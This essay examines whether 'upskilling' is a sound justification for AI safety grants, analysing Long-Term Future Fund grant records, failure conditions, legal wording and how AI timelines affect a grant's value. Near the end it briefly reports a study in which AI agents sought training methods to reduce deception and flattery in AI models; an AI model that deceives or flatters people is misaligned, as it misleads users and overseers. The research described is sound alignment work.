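# Upskilling as a justification for independent AI safety grants

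## What an upskilling grant is and who pays for it

An upskilling grant is money given to an individual for the main stated purpose of learning skills for later work. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm, several charitable funders make such grants, usually for two months to a year. In a typically worded example from March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-financed fund for reducing large-scale risks, gave one person $50,000 for six months "to upskill on technical AI safety through collaboration with researchers and self-study". The payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the grant one line in a list of 327. That line doesn't mention a paper, exam or job that the six months should lead to, though the application may have had more detail. Anyone who studies full-time for half a year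 will learn something, so it would be hard to tell whether the grant had failed.

Other grants are mixed, paying for a research project as well as training. In June 2022 the fund paid $43,600 for seven months of independent research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network) combined with learning machine-learning engineering. Mixed grants are hard to distinguish from upskilling grants, partly because the fund's list uses the phrase "research stipend" for both. One of the smallest grants was $1,000 for three months of learning and testing whether technical safety work suited the recipient, and one of the largest was $110,000 for a year of preparing for a job in the field.

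Oliver Habryka, one of the mostly part-time fund managers who evaluate applications and recommend grants, explained in the same report that he set stipends at 30% below what industry would pay. He reasoned that paying too little would lose able people to industry, while paying too much would attract applicants who expect little supervision and "can probably get away without a ton of legible progress". Many upskilling grants were well below the amount his formula would give, including one of $14,136 for six months.

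### Why pay someone to study alone

Technical AI safety researchers look for dangerous abilities in AI systems before they do harm, and for ways to build systems that people can understand, monitor and control. AI governance, a related field, deals with laws and company policies. Few people trained for either at university, so newcomers tend to come from nearby subjects. Software engineers already know many of the tools, mathematicians can follow the theory, and philosophers have long worked on questions like what it means for an agent to have a goal. The LTFF lists a three-month grant of $5,300 to someone with PhD-level mathematics who planned to replicate an interpretability paper, and a grant of $60,000 to an academic philosopher for a year of research and study.

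Funders supported independent study mainly because universities, companies and training programmes did not have enough places. Caleb Parikh, another manager, wrote in the write-ups that Bergal and colleagues published that MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, generally had many more qualified applicants than it could take. Thomas Larsen, recommending a $50,000 research grant in the same report, thought that working at an organisation is generally more productive than working alone, and told the applicant to try for a job. Larsen still backed the grant because competition for jobs was so strong that the applicant would probably not get one. On that reasoning, independent work is a second-best option, and the case for funding it weakens as more jobs and training places open up.

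In early 2019 one of the fund's managers worried that a conventional academic path could push a newcomer straight into research that makes AI more capable, and saw time for self-study as a chance to think about safety first. Some grants just cover the time before a degree. In June 2022 the fund paid $17,220 to someone who wanted to learn AI governance before starting a doctorate in science and technology policy.

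### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The LTFF started in 2017 and belonged to EA Funds, a group of donation funds linked to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where time and money do the most good. Individual donors supplied part of the LTFF's money, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45% in 2022.

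The fund's published rounds include grants for learning from 2019 onward. The smallest grant in that year's first round went to someone who wanted to study current AI techniques before a doctorate in machine learning, and the manager who recommended it felt less sure of it than of any other grant he put forward. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists two more: $10,000 for learning machine learning in order to start safety research sooner, and $23,000 for a year of building various technical skills. It also lists $75,080 for a combination of AI policy research and technical training. Alex Zhu recommended the $23,000 grant based on the person, without yet being sure which projects the recipient would take up. Zhu considered the recipient smart and productive, with useful work already done, and thought they would contribute more this way than by finishing a degree or taking a full-time job.

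The Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 and 263 grants worth about $9.1 million between March 2022 and March 2023, according to Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Applications roughly quadrupled, from 211 to 878, and the share funded rose from about one in six to three in ten. Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. The announcement, *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)*, offered grants of $1,000 to $500,000, listed career exploration among the things the fund would pay for, and allowed anonymous grants with no public report.

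The managers mostly worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside their other jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. Bergal thought the structure could not handle the load, and said the culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Bergal was mainly apologising for slow replies to applicants and saw no particular reason to think grant quality had dropped. But the managers would have had to fit any follow-up on what recipients had learned into the same few hours.

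Money then got tighter. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the same causes, collapsed in November 2022. Around the end of that year, the LTFF raised its funding bar, the lowest rating at which it would fund an application. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the fund would have rejected 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022 under the new bar. For the eleven months covered by *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported 141 grants worth $5.36 million and an acceptance rate of 19.3%.

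Over its whole life, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. It paid 327 of them, about two fifths, between January 2022 and April 2023. Any judgment of its upskilling grants therefore depends heavily on sixteen unusual months, when funding was plentiful for most of the period and the managers were overstretched.

Parikh, by then the LTFF's lead, announced the fund's closure on 11 August 2026, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page, which gives the same date for the launch of a successor. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that the managers had other work they felt was more valuable, and that other funders now ran large programmes in areas the LTFF had funded, including career transition grants. Grants to individuals were also among the kinds that caused legal trouble for the Centre for Effective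 Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects under the old managers' oversight, and about $0.9 million to the successor. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) puts the last LTFF grant round in late 2026.

### Who pays now

The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team instead of part-time managers. It accepts applications from individuals and organisations at any time, and its grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page includes training for researchers and practitioners in the fund's scope, though the fund puts more weight on getting new organisations started. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds for donors, used to recommend the LTFF but has not extended that recommendation to the new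 fund, which it plans to evaluate in early 2027.

Some of the LTFF's managers have moved their grantmaking to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which split off from the LTFF in December 2023, or to Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started in 2026. The ARM Fund supports technical research, policy and the training of new researchers, according to its *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*. In *Lightcone Commons*, the platform's launch announcement, Habryka expected funders to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round, including about $2 million each from the LTFF and the ARM Fund, and planned a new round every three months. Individuals can apply from most countries. Evaluators rank the applications in the order they would fund them, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow or picks projects directly. Because each funder has full discretion over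 its own money, the platform has no policy on whether learning is a good enough reason for a grant. Applications for the first round closed on 22 August 2026, and Habryka promised recommendations by about 22 October.

Coefficient Giving is the most explicit about paying for study. Its *Career development and transition funding* covers graduate degrees, unpaid internships, online courses and independent study, for people at any career stage and in any country. Its examples of people it would fund include a physics PhD who spends six months on a self-guided machine-learning curriculum and interpretability projects, and a software engineer who studies for three months to gain certificates in information security. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget and a CV, and can usually expect an answer within six weeks. Coefficient Giving may turn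 down people who could get equivalent support elsewhere, because the money has to make a difference. Recipients must report other income during the grant.

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began evaluating these applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, and expected to do so for several weeks. BlueDot's own Career Transition Grants pay $20,000 to $200,000 for a full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity. They have so far come to $5.3 million across 84 grants, or about $63,000 each, nearly double the LTFF's average of $34,600 at its peak. Smaller requests go to BlueDot's Rapid Grants, which it puts at $4.3 million across 1,359 grants. BlueDot requires more of grantees than the other funders' published terms do. Applications must include milestones, and grantees provide weekly updates, regular check-ins and a closing report. They return unspent money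 if they find a full-time job. In an earlier version of its terms, BlueDot named upskilling as one purpose of the grant but warned applicants against planning "six months alone with a laptop". The newer terms mention fixing a specific skill bottleneck and producing substantial work.

### The charges, and the basic defence

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published by Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh in August 2023, described invented but representative grants to show donors what their money would buy. A reader asked in the comments how the fund evaluates the success of grants for upskilling or exploration. That question underlies three criticisms of the training justification. The first is that the claim cannot fail, because nobody names a failure condition, which is an observable result, chosen before the grant starts, that would show the grant had not worked. The second is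 that funders rarely check what happened afterwards. The third is that training protects weak projects, because both applicant and funder can cite what the person learns if the research plan looks doubtful or comes to nothing.

One of the composite cases in the same post is a computer scientist who had already had a grant for upskilling, "without substantial results", and now wanted $85,000 to move into a different research area. Zhang and Parikh placed this application below the fund's bar at the time, among grants the fund would make only if it had about $7.5 million to spend in six months. The case is a small piece of evidence that the managers could sometimes see when a training grant had produced little. That seems to have counted against the applicant, though not enough to rule out further funding.

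The basic defence of upskilling grants is that a new field needs people before it can produce results. A funder who required results first would only pay people already in the field, because someone who has not yet learned to do safety research has none to show. The ARM Fund's case is that heavy investment has gone into making AI more capable while "strikingly few researchers" work on the main safety problems, especially outside the big companies.

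Funders in this area also practise hits-based giving, funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes will justify the total spending. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares this to a venture capital firm that invests in many start-ups and expects to profit from a few. If ten people each got grants for six months of study and eight drifted back to their old work, the grants could still be worth the money if one of the other two did important research. A single disappointing grant is therefore weak evidence against the policy, which is a serious reply to anyone who argues from individual cases. But this approach requires someone to count the successes. Venture investors can see which companies did well from the value of their shares. A fund that pays for study has no such measure, so it has to ask the people it funded what they went on to do.

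## How often published grants are justified by training

How often grants are justified by training depends on what counts as training. Bergal and colleagues published a table with a one-line summary of each public grant from January 2022 to April 2023. Under a narrow rule, a grant counts if its summary contains "upskill", "skill up", "build skills" or a close variant such as "skilling up". Under a broad rule, a grant also counts if its summary mentions a course, independent study, testing whether the work suits the recipient, or a change of career. Both rules count only grants that pay people for their own learning, not grants to programmes that train others.

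Thirty grants worth $813,784 meet the narrow rule. They make up about 9% of the fund's 327 grants in those sixteen months and 7% of the $12.16 million it paid out. The broad rule adds 25 grants, for a total of 55 worth about $1.2 million.

| Rule | Grants | Sum | Share of 327 grants | Share of $12.16 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow, without clearly mixed grants | 18 | $470,784 | 5.5% | 3.9% |
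| Narrow | 30 | $813,784 | 9.2% | 6.7% |
| Broad | 55 | $1,195,009 | 16.8% | 9.8% |
| Broad, plus doubtful cases and degrees | 82 | $1,885,494 | 25.1% | 15.5% |

The narrow count involves few judgment calls, because 28 of the 30 summaries use some form of "upskill" or "skill up". The other two refer to building skills, and dropping them would lower the sum to $797,364.

The broad count is less firm. Seven more grants, worth $179,450, could arguably count as training. One paid $12,600 for an internship to gain "career capital" in policy advocacy, and another paid $70,000 for writing an overview of alignment research and starting to contribute to the field. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Another 20 grants, worth $511,035, supported degrees or dissertations. A doctorate is training, but most doctoral students also produce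 research, and the case for paying them doesn't depend on someone learning by studying alone. Even with all of these included, training accounts for a quarter of the grants and less than a sixth of the money.

Training grants were also fairly small. The median narrow grant was about $17,600, and the mean was about $27,000, compared with a mean of about $37,000 for all the fund's grants in the period. Six grants of $48,000 or more make up just over half of the narrow total. The fund also spent large amounts on training programmes. It gave $316,000 to MATS in one grant, and $280,200 in two grants to PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that pairs researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. Those three grants equal nearly three quarters of the total for all 30 narrow grants. They count towards the fund's spending on producing new researchers, but programmes select and supervise their participants,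 so funding them raises different questions from paying one person a stipend.

### Mixed grants and the wording of summaries

Twelve of the 30 narrow grants, worth $343,000, clearly mixed learning with research, if independent projects count as research. Four more are arguable because their recipients planned to replicate an interpretability paper, develop a course, write articles about AI governance, or work on non-profit projects alongside their studies. Between 14 and 18 grants were entirely or almost entirely for learning, depending on how those four are classified. That is around one in twenty of all the grants the fund paid.

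The wording varies a lot, as these five summaries show:

- $33,000 for upskilling in technical safety research, in order to contribute "through an engineering or research role"
- $4,400 for "up-skilling in infrabayesianism", a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, before starting MATS
- $15,320 for two months to "build skills, and broaden action space" for projects in a gap year
- $40,250 for six months of research into the risks from nuclear weapons, and to "upskill in AI strategy"
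- $35,000 for eight months of "assisting academics, skilling up and personal research"

The infrabayesianism grant has a clear subject and next step, while the gap-year grant could cover almost anything. Only four of the 30 summaries name a particular next step: MATS, the British civil service's graduate scheme, and two doctorates. Several others mention a career in AI safety in general terms.

Some of the more specific learning plans fall outside the narrow count because they don't contain the word. One recipient got $65,000 to work through a named curriculum and complete a project. Another got $2,000 for a course in penetration testing (breaking into computer systems to find their weaknesses) and its certification exam. The narrow count therefore shouldn't be read as a list of the grants with the vaguest plans.

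Thirteen of the 30 summaries call the money a "research stipend", and seven of those thirteen don't describe any research. There may be a legal reason for this. In late 2021, Habryka recommended a $60,000 grant for six months of independent study and a few special projects, but the LTFF passed it to a private donor. He explained in the *December 2021* payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues that it is sometimes hard to prove that independent study benefits the public. A charity must be able to show such a benefit. The fund's lawyers later asked for a special note on upskilling grants in the report by Bergal and colleagues. According to that note, the fund pays people to research issues like alignment so that they "become more knowledgeable" and perhaps change career. Officially, then, an upskilling grant pays for research, and the learning follows from it. Applicants and managers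 would both have had some reason to write "research" where they meant study, though nothing public shows how often they did.

### What the table leaves out

The table has 261 lines, 66 fewer than the number of grants paid. Most of the gap comes from 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total and asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants. The other 14 missing grants are unexplained. The narrow share is 11.5% of the published lines.

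The withheld grants are probably not a random sample. Someone early in a career, unsure about staying in the field, has more reason than an established researcher to keep a grant private. The table weakly supports this. About a quarter of its lines (69 of 261) are anonymous, compared with 40% of the narrow training grants (12 of 30). If training is as common among the withheld grants as among the anonymous ones, they contain about nine more training grants, and the narrow share would be about 12%. If every withheld grant was for training, which is implausible, the share would be 25%.

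One-line summaries are a bigger problem because they can leave out that a grant was for training. The fund listed one grant of $79,120 as support for work in machine learning for AI safety, but its recipient has publicly called it an upskilling grant. Counting it would raise the narrow sum by about a tenth, to $892,904. Nobody can tell from the summaries how many other grants are like it. The table includes $35,000 for eight months of "research in AI safety" and $9,750 for a three-month stipend in technical AI safety, and either could have gone to a beginner or to an experienced researcher.

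Managers also gave training as a reason for grants whose summaries don't mention it. Linch Zhang backed a $71,000 grant for advice on how the United States regulates prediction markets, where people bet on future events, partly because the recipient had a rare knowledge of technology regulation and "cultivating this skillset" seemed valuable. In the 2021 report, Adam Gleave recommended $19,020 for ten months of safety research at Oxford, and thought the experience would help the recipient get into a top doctoral programme. Both grants centre on a real project, and neither counts under the narrow or the broad rule.

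Readers can see these examples only because the managers wrote about them at length. In the 2022–23 report, they did that for 15 grants, none of them among the 30 narrow training grants. Donors could read why the fund supported a podcast and a forecasting website, but not why it paid any particular person to upskill. Bergal had warned in the 2021 report that, with more grants and limited time, most would get a single sentence and the longer explanations would go to large or especially interesting grants. Training grants were mostly neither large nor unusual, so they were likely to get only one sentence.

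### Whether the share rose or fell

Training became a much more common reason for grants from June 2022. Of the 71 lines dated January to May 2022, none counts under the narrow rule and only four count under the broad one. Of the 190 lines dated June 2022 to April 2023, 30 count under the narrow rule and 51 (27%) under the broad one. Courses and independent study also became more common, so the growing popularity of the word "upskilling" can't explain the whole increase.

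The higher funding bar at the end of 2022 doesn't seem to have affected these grants more than others. They make up 13 of the 75 lines for the first four months of 2023, compared with 17 of 115 for the previous seven months. Their average size did fall, from about $31,000 to about $21,000. With so few grants, either change could be due to chance.

Longer comparisons rest on even smaller numbers:

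| Period | Grants paid | Narrow training grants | Share of grants | Share of money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2019 round | 13 | 2 | 15% | 20% |
| Second half of 2021 | 34 | At least 1 | 3% | 2% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | 30 | 9% | 7% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | 11 | 8% | 5% |

The 2019 figure depends mostly on one grant of $75,080, in which EA Funds paid for policy research "while skilling up in technical ML". Counting the $23,000 grant for "leveling up" technical skills would raise the share of money by several points, to 26%. The 2021 figure comes from one grant of $44,552 for "skilling up in AI alignment infrastructure". A search for the word "skilling" would miss two other grants in that round, $20,000 to give a doctoral student time to read about AI safety and find mentors, and $45,000 for an apprenticeship with an established alignment researcher.

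The figures for 2023–24 are firmer. The table that Zhang, Parikh and colleagues published has 11 grants worth $244,780 under the narrow rule and 18 worth $424,613 under the broad rule. The broad total is 13% of the grants and 8% of the money, down slightly from 17% and 10%. At least five of the 11 narrow grants are mixed, and those five account for nearly four fifths of the narrow money. By then, most of the fund's spending on grants labelled as upskilling went to people who were also doing research.

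That table's summaries are longer and more often include a goal. One $70,000 grant paid for six months of study towards a career in alignment research, during which the recipient aimed to solve one problem from a published list of 200 and develop a proposal for a paper. Zhang and colleagues mention that applicants usually supplied the descriptions and managers occasionally changed them, so whether a grant appears as "upskilling" depends largely on the applicant's wording. The same report lists $40,680 of university tuition in one line as support for technical safety research, but in the longer write-up Zhang calls it a "skill-building and career-development grant". Including it would raise the narrow share of money for the period from 4.6% to 5.3%.

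Checking whether the share kept falling would require counting grants made after April 2024. EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which anyone can download, lists 1,591 grants from all of the organisation's funds between 2017 and 2025, but it does not include the LTFF's last rounds in 2026. By then, some people who would once have asked the LTFF to pay for their studies may have applied to other funders' career transition programmes instead.

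### Common, but not quite a catch-all

Training can fairly be called a common reason for the fund's grants, especially from the summer of 2022 to the spring of 2023, when about one in four entries in the table mentioned some form of learning. Most of the fund's money did not go to people studying. Their share was about 7% by the narrow count, and 15.5% with every doubtful case and every degree included.

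Whether upskilling was a "catch-all" justification is harder to judge, because the claim is about how people used it as well as how often. Bergal and colleagues' published eligibility rules would have allowed this use. Besides meeting a basic requirement for evidence of skill, a grant generally had to either support a high-impact project or help with "empowering people pursuing impactful work", which could mean paying for time to develop skills. An applicant with a strong interest in AI safety but a doubtful project could therefore have asked for money to develop skills instead.

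If applicants had routinely added training to research proposals as insurance, though, many summaries would mix the two. Only 12 to 16 of the 261 lines do, and most of the research grants in the table don't mention learning. On the public record, training looks more like a loosely defined category of its own than an excuse added to every proposal. The prediction-market and tuition grants show that the managers' private reasoning sometimes differed from the public record. It is impossible to tell how often, because only 15 of the 327 grants have longer write-ups, and those were chosen partly because they were large or interesting.

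## What would count as failure for a training claim

Someone who asks for money "to upskill in AI safety" is making an argument with several steps. The money lets them stop other work and study. Studying gives them skills they didn't have, and those skills get them a placement, which is a job, a place in a research programme or a doctorate in the field. They then do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. Any of these steps can fail, and the failures would become visible at different times.

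| Step | What a funder could observe | When | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money buys time | Weekly hours of study, before and during the grant | First two months | The recipient studies no more than before, or would have studied just as much without the money |
| Time builds skill | The same task, attempted at the start and at the end | Last month of the grant | No clear improvement |
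| Skill leads to placement | An offer of a job, programme place or doctorate | Up to a year after the grant | No offer, or one that didn't depend on what the recipient learned |
| Placement leads to useful work that would not otherwise exist | Papers, tools or advice that people outside the recipient's team use | Two to three years after the grant | Nobody uses the work, or the next candidate in line would have done it about as well |

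The first two steps are easy to check, and a few of the LTFF's small grants included a check. The $2,000 grant for a penetration-testing certificate ended in an exam. The mathematician with $5,300 planned to replicate an interpretability paper, which gives a clear result, though a replication sometimes fails because of a problem with the paper. By contrast, an $8,720 grant from October 2022 was summarized as "3.5 months' support for ML engineering skill-up". The recipient may well have learned a lot, but it's hard to say what result would have counted as failure. Even a good test at the end needs to be paired with one at the start, because the recipient may already have had the skills.

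Placements are hard to interpret because a strong applicant might have got the same job without the grant. MATS already turned away qualified applicants, so a grant that helps one person win a place there may displace another qualified person. The gain is then the difference between two people's work, which could be small. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it thought the field already had many ways of finding and developing people, including upskilling grants, but was short of organisations that could hire them. A funder could answer that employers leave posts empty when nobody is good enough, or create new ones when they meet someone excellent. Both happen in some fields, and a funder could ask employers whether they happen in AI safety.

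The last step takes longest and involves the most judgment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and does a lot of alignment research, calls measuring the success of such research "enormously challenging" in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). A funder can still look for weaker signs, such as whether other researchers build on the work. If nobody has used any of it after three years, that counts against the grant but doesn't prove that it failed.

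The grant achieves its purpose only if all four steps hold. If each has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. About three in four grants would therefore fail, even with the fairly optimistic assumption of 70% for each step.

### How failure becomes nearly impossible

People don't usually talk about upskilling grants as if three in four fail, partly because they count several different outcomes as success. The LTFF told a reader in 2023 that these grants often helped people move into impactful work "in or outside of the specific area" they had studied. The summary of its $1,000 grant gives the purpose as testing personal fit and "potentially" moving to a career in alignment. By that standard, the grant succeeds even if the recipient doesn't move into alignment, because they have still tested their fit.

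Each of these outcomes can be worth something. The trouble comes from adding them up. Consider a grant that would count as a success if the recipient did any of the following:

- got a job or programme place in AI safety
- finished a paper or project
- started a relevant doctorate
- did useful work in another area
- learned that they were unsuited to the field

If each of the five outcomes has a 40% chance and they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one is about 92%. This is higher than the 24% in the previous calculation because it requires only one outcome from a list rather than success at every step in a chain, not because the grant has improved.

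The outcomes wouldn't really be independent. People who finish a good paper are more likely to get a job, and this overlap lowers the chance of at least one success. But getting a safety job and learning that one is unsuited rarely happen to the same person in the same year. If those two never occur together and the other three are independent, that chance rises from 92% to about 96%. So 92% isn't an estimate for any real fund, but a list like this one makes at least one success very likely under a wide range of assumptions.

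If each outcome had a 30% chance without the money, a similar person without a grant would still have an 83% chance of at least one success. The grant in this example raises the chance of each outcome by a third, which would be an excellent result. Yet if an evaluator asked only whether anything good had happened, 92% of recipients would say yes, and so would 83% of people who got nothing.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the problem. Say that a grant worked if the recipient went on to do useful work they would not have done without it. Before hearing any news, a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular grant worked. Then the recipient reports some good outcome from a long list, of a kind that is 95% likely if the grant worked and 90% likely if it did not. The new probability is:

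(0.95 × 0.50) ÷ (0.95 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.514

The funder's probability has risen from 50% to 51.4%. Reaching 90% would take 41 independent pieces of evidence this weak. A report of no good outcomes would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 33%, but only about one recipient in 13 would send one.

A narrower outcome is much more informative. If a research job within a year is 40% likely when the grant worked and 10% likely when it didn't, a funder who was 50% confident that the grant worked should become 80% confident after hearing of such a job, and 40% confident after hearing there was none. The drop to 40% is small because, on these numbers, most grants that work don't lead to a job within a year.

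A grant can still have several goals. The funder can list the outcomes beforehand and say roughly what each is worth. If a career in safety research is worth 20 times as much as an early and well-founded decision to leave, a funder that records both as "success" loses most of the information, and one that adds outcomes to the list after seeing what happened loses nearly all of it.

### The legal note

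The special note that the LTFF's lawyers asked for puts upskilling grants under one of the fund's charitable purposes, which is to encourage "qualified and thoughtful individuals" to think about global catastrophic risks and find solutions to them. Recipients are meant to become more knowledgeable "and/or potentially change their career path".

Under that wording, almost the only grants that fail are those whose recipients don't study. A recipient who reads about alignment for six months and then returns to their old job still meets it, because they have become more knowledgeable. The "and/or" makes a career change optional, and "potentially" means that even the optional part needn't happen.

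This is proper. Lawyers need to establish that a charity spends its money on charitable purposes, and education is traditionally one of them. A bursary is still charitable if the student fails the exam. The Charity Commission's *Governing document CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* sets out similar purposes for a separate British charity concerned with emerging technologies, which exists to advance education for the public benefit and can do so by making grants to individuals who carry out research. A charity can fulfil these purposes without knowing whether any particular grant changed anything.

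A donor trying to reduce the risk from AI wants to know whether a grant produced useful work that wouldn't otherwise have been done. A grant can easily pass the legal test and fail this one, and the reverse is also possible. Oliver Habryka thought the $60,000 study grant was worth making even though the LTFF passed it to a private donor on legal grounds. The note is therefore good evidence that the LTFF could lawfully pay people to learn, but not that the learning did any good. A fund that reported "the recipient became more knowledgeable" as its result would be addressing a regulator's concern and leaving the donor's question unanswered.

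### Learning that someone is unsuited

Funders can fairly answer the complaint about long lists of outcomes by pointing out that newcomers often can't tell in advance whether they are suited to research. Someone can like the subject but be unable to spend months on experiments that mostly fail. A person who finds this out halfway through a doctorate has lost years and used up a supervisor's time, whereas a typical upskilling grant lasts about half a year and costs about $27,000. A funder might reasonably count some departures as good results, and prefer a group of recipients in which a third leave to one in which everybody stays, because the second group probably includes people who should have left.

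Testing fit is a real benefit, and the most basic prediction it commits its defenders to is that unsuited people leave. If a third of recipients are unsuited and the grants reveal it, about ten of the people who received the LTFF's 30 narrowly defined training grants from 2022–23 should have decided to leave. If none did, that would be strong evidence against the fit-testing claim, since the chance of picking 30 suited people from such a pool is less than one in 100,000. A few recipients leaving wouldn't settle much either way.

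If the grants test fit, the people who stay in the field should on average have done better work during their grants than those who leave. A talented researcher without savings may give up sooner than a weak one whose family can support them, and in that case the grant has tested how long each can go without a salary. Those who leave should also do so earlier than they would have without the grant. Someone who would have dropped the idea after a month of evening reading saves no time by being paid to study for six months.

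Finally, the recipient or the funder should decide beforehand what result would mean "unsuited", as at least one recipient has done. Otherwise almost any experience can be counted as a successful test of fit. Slow progress might mean that the person is unsuited, or that the field is hard and they need another six months. If a funder accepts the first explanation from people who leave and the second from people who reapply, it isn't testing anyone's fit.

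### One failure among many

The other reply comes from hits-based giving. EA Funds says of the new Transformative AI Fund that most grants will return little or nothing, and that "what pays for the portfolio is the occasional home run". It adds that a donor who disagrees may have a good reason not to give. This is more candid than most fundraising. The logic is sound when applied to single grants, because one disappointing case, however embarrassing, is weak evidence about whether the policy was wrong.

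A whole portfolio can also disappoint, and the number of grants needed to notice depends on the hit rate the funder expected. At a rate of 5%, there is a 21% chance of no hits in 30 grants, so that result could simply be bad luck. With 55 grants, the number of LTFF training grants from 2022–23 under the broad count, the chance falls to 6%, and most people would start to doubt the 5% rate. If the funder expected only a 2% rate, though, 55 grants without a hit would happen a third of the time. It would take about 150 grants to bring that chance below 5%.

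A funder who never states an expected success rate can keep lowering it to explain the failures, claiming 2% after 55 failures and 1% after 150. Writing the rate down before the results come in fixes this, so the frequent criticism that hits-based giving is impossible to test seems too harsh.

The description of a hit also needs to be fixed in advance. Among 55 people able and motivated enough to get a grant, one or two will probably do something impressive within a few years, whatever anyone paid them to study. A funder who looks for a success afterwards will find one. To count in favour of the grants, a hit should be big enough to cover the cost of the others, and the recipient should have been unlikely to manage it alone. The 30 narrow grants cost $813,784 in total, so a single hit would need to be worth about that much.

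### How long the skills stay useful

Whether a grant is worth its cost depends partly on how many years the recipient will use what they learned. A simple formula shows how:

value = (change in the chance of placement × yearly value of the work × years of use) − cost

The change in the chance of placement is the difference the grant makes, so it is zero for a recipient who would have got the job anyway. The yearly value is what a funder would pay for a year of the person's work, beyond their salary and the value of what the next candidate would have done. Nobody can look this number up. The formula also leaves out smaller benefits, like a useful decision to leave the field.

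Suppose a $27,000 grant, close to the average for the LTFF's narrow training grants, raises the chance of placement from 30% to 40%. If each year of work is worth $50,000, the grant buys $5,000 of expected value for every year the skills stay useful.

| Years of use | Expected benefit | Value after cost | Increase in the chance of placement needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $15,000 | −$12,000 | 18 percentage points |
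| 15 | $75,000 | +$48,000 | 3.6 percentage points |

The same grant to the same person loses money in one case and nearly triples it in the other. It breaks even if the person's skills stay useful for 5.4 years after they find a job. For someone who started studying in January 2027 and found a job a year later, that would be the middle of 2033.

Many AI forecasters doubt that human researchers have that long. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. If they are right, the person in the example would finish studying at about the time the job disappeared, and the whole $27,000 would be lost. OpenAI hopes to have an automated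 AI researcher by March 2028, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

Others expect a much longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the November forecast, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. On that timeline, the person in the example would use the training for about 12 years, and the grant would be worth $33,000. That value may be a little high, since AI could take over safety research well before it takes over everything else.

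AI has already taken over some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed methods, trained a model and tried to improve its scores on safety tests. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers worked on the same tests for up to eight hours each. The best of the agents' methods beat the humans', and starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help. However, eight hours is not long for research, and the problems had ready-made public tests. Chen and colleagues contrast them with problems where nobody can reliably tell whether a solution works.

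For upskilling grants, that contrast may matter more than any overall date. Six months spent learning to improve a model's score on an existing safety test would build a skill that AI agents already have. Learning to judge whether a test measures the right thing, or to get a regulator to act on the result, might stay useful for longer. If a grant summary only mentions "upskilling", a donor can't tell which kind of skill the grant would build or estimate how many years it would be useful.

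The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would object to the idea of an end date. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that AI will amplify what people can do, which makes this the best time to build skills that complement it. Someone who wrongly bets on being replaced will have wasted that chance. In the formula, amplification would raise the yearly value of the work. If AI doubled that value to $100,000, even three years of use would leave the example grant $3,000 ahead.

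The recent record gives some support to the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The most aggressive forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace their own scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The November forecast also depends heavily on one recent estimate, by the evaluation group METR, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo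 had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

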